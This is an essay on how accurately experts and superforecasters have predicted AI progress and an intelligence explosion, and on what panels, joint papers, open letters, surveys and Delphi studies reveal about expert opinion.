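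The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested long-range forecasting by collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and comparing them with what happened. After about fifteen years, his highly educated experts had predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, according to Kahneman and Klein, who blame the task rather than the experts. If the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways no expert could have predicted. The superforecasters Tetlock later identified proved their skill mainly on questions that resolved within about a year.

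### Predictions that came too soon

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. Both men had seen programs succeed quickly on small, well-defined problems, where they got good feedback, and they extended that confidence to problems where they had no feedback.

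These quotations are a biased sample of what researchers thought at the time. People repeat them because they were bold and wrong, and rarely quote the cautious colleagues who declined to name a date.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They found that experts disagreed widely and that the most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. A spreadsheet error also led them to report that they couldn't tell expert predictions from lay ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts identified the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, but critics still cite the result as evidence that AI experts have no special knowledge of timing. Even if the result had been correct, it would have been ambiguous, since lay people who take their dates from experts will give similar ones.

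The clustering of predictions at 15 to 25 years ahead reflects worse on the experts. If the predicted date is always about twenty years away, it looks less like the result of a calculation than a date chosen because it is soon enough to interest people but too distant to embarrass the forecaster.

### The 2022 tournament

More recent forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 forecasting questions that have since resolved. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table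 gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Neither the specialists nor the superforecasters predicted these four scores well, but the specialists came closer. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of about 65. They weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all four scores. If we treat them as a single surprise, the ratio is between 2 and 4, which is a modest reason to listen to specialists more.

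Other results from the tournament weaken even that. Specialists in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes them seem like better forecasters when it happens. Across all resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

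Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these formulas because they concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

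### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, LEAP, has repeated some of these errors. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

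A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the result may not show four years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. A model that can solve 20% of such problems in the long run will get at least five out of 15 right about one time in six. The experts were clearly wrong about the score, but it is much less clear how wrong they were about AI's ability to program.

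The panel also forecast METR's measure of the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In the spring of 2026, when the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The rise from 1.5 hours was already more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The forecasts could still prove right, but only if the best result rose very little more by the end of the year.

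Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by the autumn of 2027. The median expert gave 2030, and so evidently expected the trend to slow sharply. The superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress than the experts in 2022, gave 2028, which suggests that they had learned from their misses.

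Medians also don't show how much the panelists differ. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. They can't all be good judges of the question, and nobody knows yet which of them are.

### The moving date of human-level AI

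The best-known series of AI forecasts comes from AI Impacts' surveys. Each forecast is the year by which respondents, taken together, give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of existing. Portfolio gives the figures for all four surveys.

| Year of survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

(AI Impacts gives 2060 for the 2022 survey on its own wiki.) The date came 27 years closer in eight years, unlike the old pattern in which it stayed about twenty years away.

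Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and the later ones could turn out to be less accurate than the earlier ones. The table does show that researchers found the news surprising. People who expect their forecast to be earlier next year should make it earlier now, so three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers habitually react too slowly. The evidence for this is weak, though, because 12 of the 19 years of movement came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That may have been one big surprise, which wouldn't help predict the direction of the next one.

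An older survey makes the trend look even less steady. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to four groups, including attendees of AI conferences and the field's most-cited researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance. Their definition was easier to meet, since a machine only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and they surveyed a different mix of people. Still, if the series starts with this survey, the median date moves two decades later and then returns almost to 2040.

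The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey also gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, but this counts only slightly against the forecast, which implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

### Forecasts that erred the other way

Recent forecasts of AI have been too high on some measures and too low on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they seemed especially likely to overestimate AI. Their median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics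 problems, where they predicted 40% and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%) and far too low on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

The overshoot most relevant here is about the intelligence explosion itself. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and an explosion follows in 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the contributors, explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028. His co-authors had later dates, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. So if 2027 passes without an explosion, that alone won't prove them wrong.

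They have since admitted a more specific error, about the strength of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This is the quantity that people arguing about an intelligence explosion most need to get right. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI systems that couldn't yet do all the coding to speed up AI research less. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

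Then, in August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes the group's November update, whose title contains the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and this group does so in public, which most don't. But if a date can move several years later and back again within twenty months, nobody should treat it as accurate to within a year or two.

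### The pilot study on a threefold speed-up

Almost all the forecasts so far concern what AI will be able to do. An exception is the pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters about a threefold speed-up of AI progress, first without conditions and then supposing that AI had reached various levels of research ability.

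They measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a developer doubles its computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold. Progress would count as a threefold speed-up if effective compute grew by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

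| Supposing that | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but this is true only if AI succeeds. A superforecaster who gives 8% overall and 18% if AI succeeds, and who thinks success is 30% likely, must give less than 4% if it fails to be consistent. An expert whose estimate would barely change if AI succeeded can't change it much if AI fails either, unless he was nearly certain it would succeed. After a failure, the two would be further apart than before.

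The experts' answers are also puzzling because learning that AI beats people at month-long projects hardly changes their forecast, but learning that it can replace researchers raises it above 50%. They apparently think research includes a lot of work that even a month-long project doesn't test. The superforecasters who stay sceptical in the last row hold a view similar to Ben's from the growth model, in which AI does all the research and progress still doesn't take off.

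All of these numbers are weak evidence. If the 8 experts were a random sample, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would have a 93% chance of containing the wider group's median, and on several questions participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. But the experts weren't a random sample. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, all had experience in forecasting AI trends, and METR says that they don't represent AI experts in general. Some participants also seem to have understood the threefold speed-up differently from how the organisers intended.

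The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or world energy use doubling in a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap didn't close even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

### From benchmark scores to the feedback loop

Even an excellent record of forecasting benchmark scores over the next few years would be weak evidence that a group of experts is right about the intelligence explosion. Suppose Ana expects progress to accelerate once AI does the research, and Ben expects it to fizzle out. While people still do most of the research, both can extend the same trend lines and make the same forecasts, so a good record would barely favor either view over the other (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

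Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the 2025 questions. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because one gives those scores less weight as evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about the risk of extinction or similar catastrophes, so short-run accuracy can't settle that dispute either.

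Benchmarks also leave out much of what researchers do. RE-Bench, which METR built to measure progress towards automating AI research, consists of seven machine-learning problems with clear goals and quick feedback. By the end of 2025 AI had scored 1.13 on it, where 1 is the level of human experts. But as Epoch AI notes, real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once, so a high score doesn't imply that AI can do all of it.

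Then there is the danger of relying on extrapolation because it has worked so far. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. It had the form

N(t) ∝ 1 / (t* − t)

where N is the population, t is the date and t* is the date at which N becomes infinite. They put t* at Friday 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the intelligence explosion that appeared a month before that date, opens with this example and observes that the population remained finite. On this curve the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so growth keeps speeding up. Starting from three billion people in 1960, the formula gives more than 25 billion by 2020, and the true figure was under 8 billion. Growth began to slow within about a decade of publication, after two millennia of data that fitted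 the curve.

Von Foerster wrongly assumed that an accelerating process would keep accelerating. Someone who extends today's steady trend in AI could make the opposite mistake and miss an acceleration that hasn't started yet. A good fit to past data does little to prevent either mistake.

Better tests would use forecasts of quantities for which Ana and Ben predict different values before anything dramatic happens. A capability milestone usually isn't enough. For instance, according to Grace, respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to download and fine-tune a large language model on its own. That is a piece of AI research, but Ana and Ben both expect AI to manage it.

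Ana and Ben do disagree about how long successive improvements take. If AI did all the research and the first doubling of software quality took 4.5 months, Ana would expect an eightfold improvement after about ten and a half months, and Ben after eighteen. Researchers could test these forecasts in under two years, though they would have to separate out the effect of growing computing power. The test can't begin until AI does nearly all the research, so it would provide only a late warning.

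Forecasters could start sooner by forecasting how much AI speeds up research. Someone who expects an explosion and a sceptic could each give a probability that Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of this, about 9% against a threshold of 15%, will pass 12% by a certain date. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision was about this kind of quantity, and the group could correct itself without waiting for an explosion. The pilot study's question about threefold acceleration also has a deadline at the start of 2029, and a larger panel could answer it now.

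Accuracy on these questions would be much better evidence than accuracy on benchmarks, though only about the first part of the loop.

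## Panels, joint papers and open letters

Surveys are slow, and it may be decades before anyone can score forecasts of an intelligence explosion. People who want to know what experts think therefore tend to look at which statements they have signed. In 2009 the chairs of a panel of leading AI scientists reported that its members were sceptical about an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 one of those chairs, Eric Horvitz, was among 22 authors who warned that AI companies might soon trigger one.

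Each document shows that some competent people held a view. Neither shows how many others rejected it, because nobody asked them.

### Names without a denominator

Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and only 5% of them expect an intelligence explosion. Those 500 people could fill twenty panels of 25. An organiser who wants 25 signatures will get them whether 5% of the field agrees with her or 95% does, so the finished list has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of opinion in the field. The list lacks a denominator, the number of people who had a chance to agree or refuse.

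| Format | Who chooses the people | Who writes the text | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed panel | The organisation or its chairs | Usually the chairs | It disappears unless the chairs mention it |
| Joint paper | The lead authors | The lead authors, with comments from the rest | People who disagree decline to join, or get the wording softened |
| Open letter | The organisers approach famous people, then often let anyone sign | The organisers | People who disagree don't sign |
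| International assessment | Governments nominate advisers, and a chair recruits writers | The writers | The writers describe a range of views |
| Delphi study | The researchers who run it | Nobody, since participants answer set questions | It tends to shrink from round to round |

Of these, only the Delphi study routinely produces a percentage, and it is a percentage of the people who took part.

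American opponents of evolution published a list of more than a thousand scientists who doubted Darwin's theory. The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, replied with a joke list of scientists who accept it and are named Steve, or a variant such as Stephen or Stephanie. About 1% of Americans have such a name, and the list passed 1,400. If Steves are typical, about 140,000 scientists would be willing to sign. This gives readers the rough denominator that petitions leave out.

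In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement gives no probability of extinction and doesn't explain how AI would cause it. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and dismisses the idea of an intelligence explosion could sign it as readily as one who expects both extinction and an intelligence explosion.

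People also sign open letters for their own reasons. Two months earlier, another letter had asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, asked early signatories why they had signed and found that few were preoccupied with the runaway AI that dominated the press coverage.

Still, a letter can refute a universal claim. A handful of signatures on the May 2023 letter was enough to disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction.

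### The panel of 2008–09

Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. They were prominent researchers, but one society's president had assembled them. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which already framed the worry as something that needed explaining.

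The panel split into three subgroups, one on the pace and control of AI. After months of email and phone calls, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. AAAI names 19 people who attended.

In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

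The two chairs wrote *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* before the panel had issued a final report, and it appeared in a book of essays three years later (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). They gave no vote count, so "overall" could mean 14 sceptics out of 25 or 24 out of 25. They also recommended sharing the reasons for the scientists' comfort but didn't say what those reasons were.

It is also unclear which claim the panel doubted. Horvitz and Selman describe an intelligence explosion as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves. This description includes the feedback loop but no growth rate or date. The panelists may have doubted that it would ever happen, or only that it would happen soon. Some of them recommended research to define the term better.

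At least one member, David McAllester, who had chaired the subgroup, was much less comfortable than the summary suggests. He told someone who wrote to him that many people had supported the wording, but that he personally thought a chain reaction in AI within the next few decades shouldn't be dismissed, and that he was trying his hardest to bring one about. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper report that McAllester considers it inevitable that machines will design smarter versions of themselves, and calls the result "incredibly dangerous". A reader of the interim report could not tell that any member held these views.

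Horvitz's own position was unclear. According to a 2009 press report quoted in Commonweal, he compared ideas about superhuman machines to the Rapture, the belief that the faithful will be swept up to heaven. But when an interviewer asked whether he found the singularity ridiculous, he said no, and that he had mixed feelings.

Sceptics still cite the panel. Thorstad opens his 2024 paper by saying that the association "recently convened" it, although the members had met fifteen years earlier. His case against rapid growth doesn't depend on the panel, and he also says that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the hypothesis he attacks. But a reader who stopped after the first page would mistake a 2009 judgement for the field's current view.

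### The paper of September 2026

The joint paper by Chan and colleagues, which defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, has 22 authors, including Bengio, Hinton and Horvitz. Thirteen give a university affiliation. Three give only a technology company: Horvitz at Microsoft, Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI and Jack Clark at Anthropic. The other six work for policy and research organisations. At least two of the university researchers also have company ties. The economist Anton Korinek lists Anthropic next to his university, and *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* as reporting that Dawn Song of Berkeley is also Meta's vice president of AI research. All 22 wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper does not commit these companies to anything.

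The group is more varied than the 2009 panel, with an economist and a philosopher as well as computer scientists. By Tucker's standard, that makes shared training a weaker explanation for their agreement. But joining was voluntary, and anyone who thought the idea was nonsense would have had little reason to help write a paper on how governments should prepare for it.

The paper makes much stronger claims about automation than about its consequences. It describes AI as "on track" to take over most AI research within a few years, and perhaps all of it. It says preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an intelligence explosion, but calls the evidence mixed and partly indirect. It also names several frictions that might prevent an explosion and acknowledges that productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the level an explosion would require.

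The paper gives no probability, which is understandable with 22 authors. Three authors who put the chance of an explosion within ten years at 5%, 30% and 80%, for example, could never agree on a number, but all three could sign a sentence saying that automation "could" cause one and that governments should prepare. Joint authorship therefore shows that each author considers the possibility serious enough to deserve urgent attention, which is informative, especially from OpenAI's chief scientist. It doesn't show that any of them thinks an explosion is more likely than not.

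Some press coverage dropped part of this caution. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote in Axios that, according to the paper's authors, AI that automates its own improvement "will create" an explosion, and added further down that they considered it far from certain. Stan kept the paper's more cautious "could".

HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, relaying the *Guardian*, noted that Yann LeCun did not help write the paper. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, so readers might take his absence for dissent. He is a prominent sceptic, but an author list doesn't show that, because it doesn't distinguish people who refused to join from people who were never invited.

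Some of the names on this paper also appear on earlier warnings, so adding up the lists counts some people more than once. Chan and colleagues support their claims about risk by citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, which credits six of the paper's 22 authors, and a 2024 article in *Science*, which seven of the 22 co-wrote. Ten of the 22 are named on at least one of the two. The three documents are useful if each adds new arguments, but they represent far fewer experts than their separate lists suggest.

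### What changed between 2009 and 2026

The two documents don't show that AI researchers used to dismiss an intelligence explosion and have since come to accept the idea, because both could exist without any researcher changing her mind. Suppose 20% of leading researchers took the idea seriously in both years. A typical panel of 25 would include about five of them, and its chairs could fairly report overall scepticism. In 2026, an organiser could easily find 22 such researchers among thousands.

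Only Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, took part in both. The paper does not show what the other 23 panelists think now.

AI Impacts asked similar people the same question about an intelligence explosion in 2016 and 2023, and the mean answer was 44% both times. Opinion could have moved before 2016 or after 2023, but the survey doesn't show the swing that the two documents suggest.

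Horvitz gradually moved from telling the public that the feared outcomes were unlikely to asking researchers to investigate them. By 2014 he had persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year study of AI. Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, included superintelligence and an "intelligence explosion" among the topics to investigate. He thought such research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or help make them less likely. He also expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

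In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about the same time, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members found them alarmist. He wrote that five years later sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. This is an insider's impression rather than a count, but the reason he gives for the change is evidence about AI.

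Someone in Horvitz's position need not have changed his mind about the mechanism. Suppose a researcher has always thought that if AI took over AI research, there would be a 30% chance of an explosion. In 2009, when researchers openly called the field's progress disappointing, he might have given AI a 5% chance of taking over AI research by 2035. His probability of an explosion by then would have been 1.5%, which fits the phrase "low likelihood". If he now gives AI an 80% chance of taking over the research by 2035, his probability of an explosion is 24%, and a call for urgent preparation makes sense. His 30% estimate hasn't changed, and neither has the average answer to AI Impacts' conditional question.

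The 2009 panel's doubts are weak evidence today because they may have depended on a slow pace of progress that no longer holds. The chairs never published the panel's reasons, so nobody can check which of them still apply. The 2026 paper, by contrast, presents its model, its figures and the weak points in both, so critics can say exactly where they think it goes wrong.

The clearest change is in who is willing to warn publicly about an intelligence explosion. In 2009 the warnings came from futurists and novelists, and a panel of scientists set out to reassure people. By 2026 a chief scientist and a company founder whose own staff are automating AI research were giving the warnings.

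### The AAAI panel of 2025 and its 76%

AAAI convened another presidential panel on the future of AI research, which reported in March 2025. This time the panel also ran a survey. Of the 475 people who responded, about two-thirds were academics, and 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

This is a count, so it is more precise than "overall skepticism". But the 475 respondents were volunteers, and a sample with so many academics will underrepresent people at frontier companies, who tend to see fewer obstacles.

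The bigger problem is how people have used the number. The technology website Futurism reported it as most researchers saying that the industry was pouring billions into a dead end. The survey had no question about whether the spending was wasted, when AGI would arrive, or whether AI could speed up AI research.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could easily have been among the 76%. She might think that today's methods won't reach AGI on their own but will produce systems good enough at research to find methods that do. She could put the chance of reaching AGI by scaling alone at 20%, and by any route at 80%. Ana and Ben disagree about whether research speeds up or slows down once AI does it, but both could have ticked "unlikely", because the question was only about what current methods can reach.

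What counts as "current AI approaches" also changes over time. Companies have since relied increasingly on training models to reason through problems by trial and error, which some respondents would call scaling and others a new approach. I suspect people quote the figure so widely because it is one of the few numbers on AGI with a professional society's name on it.

### Describing disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes disagreement instead of seeking one forecast that everybody could accept. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 governments and international bodies nominated advisers. According to the report, by 2030 AI progress could slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI starts to speed up AI research. The report also gives the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates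 separately when it covers the pilot study on a threefold speed-up.

Nobody has to give up an opinion to get a text like this published, so it is a more honest record than "overall skepticism". But a range doesn't show how many people hold each view. "Experts disagree" is true whether a profession splits 50–50 or 95–5. Without probabilities, a range from slowdown to dramatic acceleration rules out almost nothing. Climate scientists on the UN's climate panel gave a probability in 2013, when they called their range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide "likely", which they define as a probability of at least 66%.

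CSET's report on automated AI research instead sets out the assumptions behind experts' differing views and suggests indicators to track. This is more useful while evidence is still coming in, because readers can use the indicators to see whose assumptions hold up.

### Seeking convergence

Other organisers try to reduce disagreement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) came out of a two-day workshop at which 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government discussed AI that does AI research on its own. They reached "a general agreement" on how the risks could arise, along with two thresholds and four policy recommendations. That much agreement in two days may have come from good arguments, but it may also have come from politeness or the presence of someone senior.

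A Delphi study removes some of that pressure, because nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person. Participants answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own.

The answers usually get closer together, but this alone doesn't make them more accurate. Suppose five experts start at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%, and after each round everyone moves halfway towards the mean without having learned anything about AI. By the third round, their answers run from about 24% to 41%. The range has shrunk from 70 points to under 18, and the mean is still 30%.

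The method helps when the people who know least change their estimates most. If the expert at 5% has good evidence and keeps her estimate while the others move halfway, the mean falls to 27.5% in the second round. The mean would fall by the same amount if she had no good evidence and were just stubborn.

In late 2025 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. According to GlobeNewswire (2026), the specialists assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They judged that 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. With cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. The announcement gives these final judgements but not how much the specialists changed their answers between rounds, so readers can't tell whether they agreed from the start.

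A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. A severe enough hurricane would meet the financial threshold, so anyone who takes "catastrophe" to mean the end of civilisation will badly misunderstand the result.

The researchers also warn against combining the 18 risks into one figure, because the categories overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event.

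The study is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion. Self-improvement appears only as one example of a dangerous capability, alongside autonomy and persuasion, and people who specialise in AI risk are more likely than other researchers to think the risks are large. The study works well as a ranking of the dangers that such specialists see, which is what the organisers set out to produce.

### What "most researchers" think

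Prominent researchers often make their own public claims about what their colleagues believe. In October 2023 LeCun wrote on social media that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios, and described Hinton, Bengio and a couple of others as vocal exceptions. In December 2024 Hinton told BBC radio that most experts expected AI to become smarter than people within about 20 years.

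LeCun and Hinton are each half right. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, so LeCun is correct if believing in doomsday means expecting it. He is wrong if it means taking the possibility seriously, since about half of the respondents to the next survey put the chance at 10% or more. In that later survey, which took place in the same month as Hinton's interview, the date for machines that can do every task was 2042. That was 18 years away, which fits what Hinton said, but the date for every occupation was 2098.

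After a discussion in June 2023, Hinton and Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2008–09 panel, said that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on risks, as climate scientists roughly have on climate change, because it would help governments make good policy. They proposed listing the key technical questions and developing a shared view on each. They started with whether AI models understand the world, and agreed that the models do.

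That October, Ng told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt their competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Their agreement about understanding had made no visible difference to their disagreement about risk. The plan was sensible, but they had started with a question whose answer mattered little. People arguing about an intelligence explosion would do better to start with whether returns to research effort exceed 1, because somebody would have to change a forecast once they had the answer.

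Neither LeCun nor Hinton said how he knew what his colleagues thought, and researchers are bad at guessing this. Michael and colleagues tested it in the NLP Community Metasurvey, which they reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the field they thought would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did.

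The metasurvey also had a non-response problem. About two-thirds of its 480 respondents were from the group of researchers it was designed for, and they made up perhaps 5% of that group. If enthusiasts for scaling were too busy to respond, their true share is higher than 17%. But for the average guess to be right, everyone else would have to have been more than four times as likely to respond as the enthusiasts were.

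A more plausible explanation is that researchers judged the field by the people they heard about most. The companies that believed in scaling were producing the models everyone was discussing, while colleagues who doubted it had no comparable way to make their doubts known. Open letters and joint papers could similarly mislead researchers about their colleagues' views on an intelligence explosion, because they make signers much more visible than everyone else.

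## What a lack of agreement does and does not show

Nobody has shown that AI researchers agree there will be an intelligence explosion. Critics can cite this as a reason to reject the idea, and governments can cite it as a reason to wait. Whether it is a good reason depends on why researchers don't agree.

### Four ways to have no consensus

"There is no scientific consensus that X" can be true of four very different professions. The table shows hypothetical answers from 100 experts in each when asked how likely X is.

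| State of the profession | What the 100 experts might say | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that X is false | 97 say below 5% | X is probably false, provided they would have been unlikely to agree on this if X were true |
| They are divided | 50 say about 90%, 50 say about 10% | At least one camp is badly wrong, but the head count doesn't show which |
| They are individually unsure | Nearly all say about 45% | The available evidence is inconclusive, and 45% is a sensible estimate |
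| They haven't studied X | 90 have no opinion, 10 give scattered answers | Almost nothing |

Experts may lack a consensus for a claim because they agree that it is false. "There is no scientific consensus that homeopathy cures cancer" is true, but it badly understates scientists' rejection of the claim. The same wording about an intelligence explosion can make readers think experts have rejected the idea, although the speaker hasn't claimed that.

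Each of the other three states has a different remedy. If experts are divided, they need a test whose result both camps would accept. If they are unsure, they need better data. If they haven't studied the question, someone has to pay them to study it. Waiting for agreement only makes sense if somebody is doing these things in the meantime.

The surveys rule out a consensus that the argument for an intelligence explosion is wrong, since fewer than a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave it the lowest of five likelihood ratings. The lack of agreement takes different forms in different groups. Most people who write AI papers haven't studied the question. Economists who estimate returns to research effort are unsure, because some of their estimated ranges include values both above and below 1. Forecasters are divided about how bad the consequences would be.

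### "I would have heard about it by now"

People infer a lot from silence. Someone who hears a rumour that the prime minister died this morning, and who has followed the news all day without seeing a word about it, can safely dismiss the rumour. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed this kind of reasoning in a 2010 book and in a chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account of when it works, and they list his five conditions:

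1. Somebody investigates such matters and reports on them (source existence).
2. These people would find out if the claim were true, and would report it (reliable coverage).
3. They have had enough time to do so (sufficient interval).
4. The person drawing the inference has heard no such report (silence).
5. She would have heard it if they had made one (receptivity).

Goldberg holds that a true belief counts as knowledge if all five conditions are met. They are met when the rumour is about the prime minister. When it is about a minor poet in a distant country, coverage is poor, so a lack of reports shows little.

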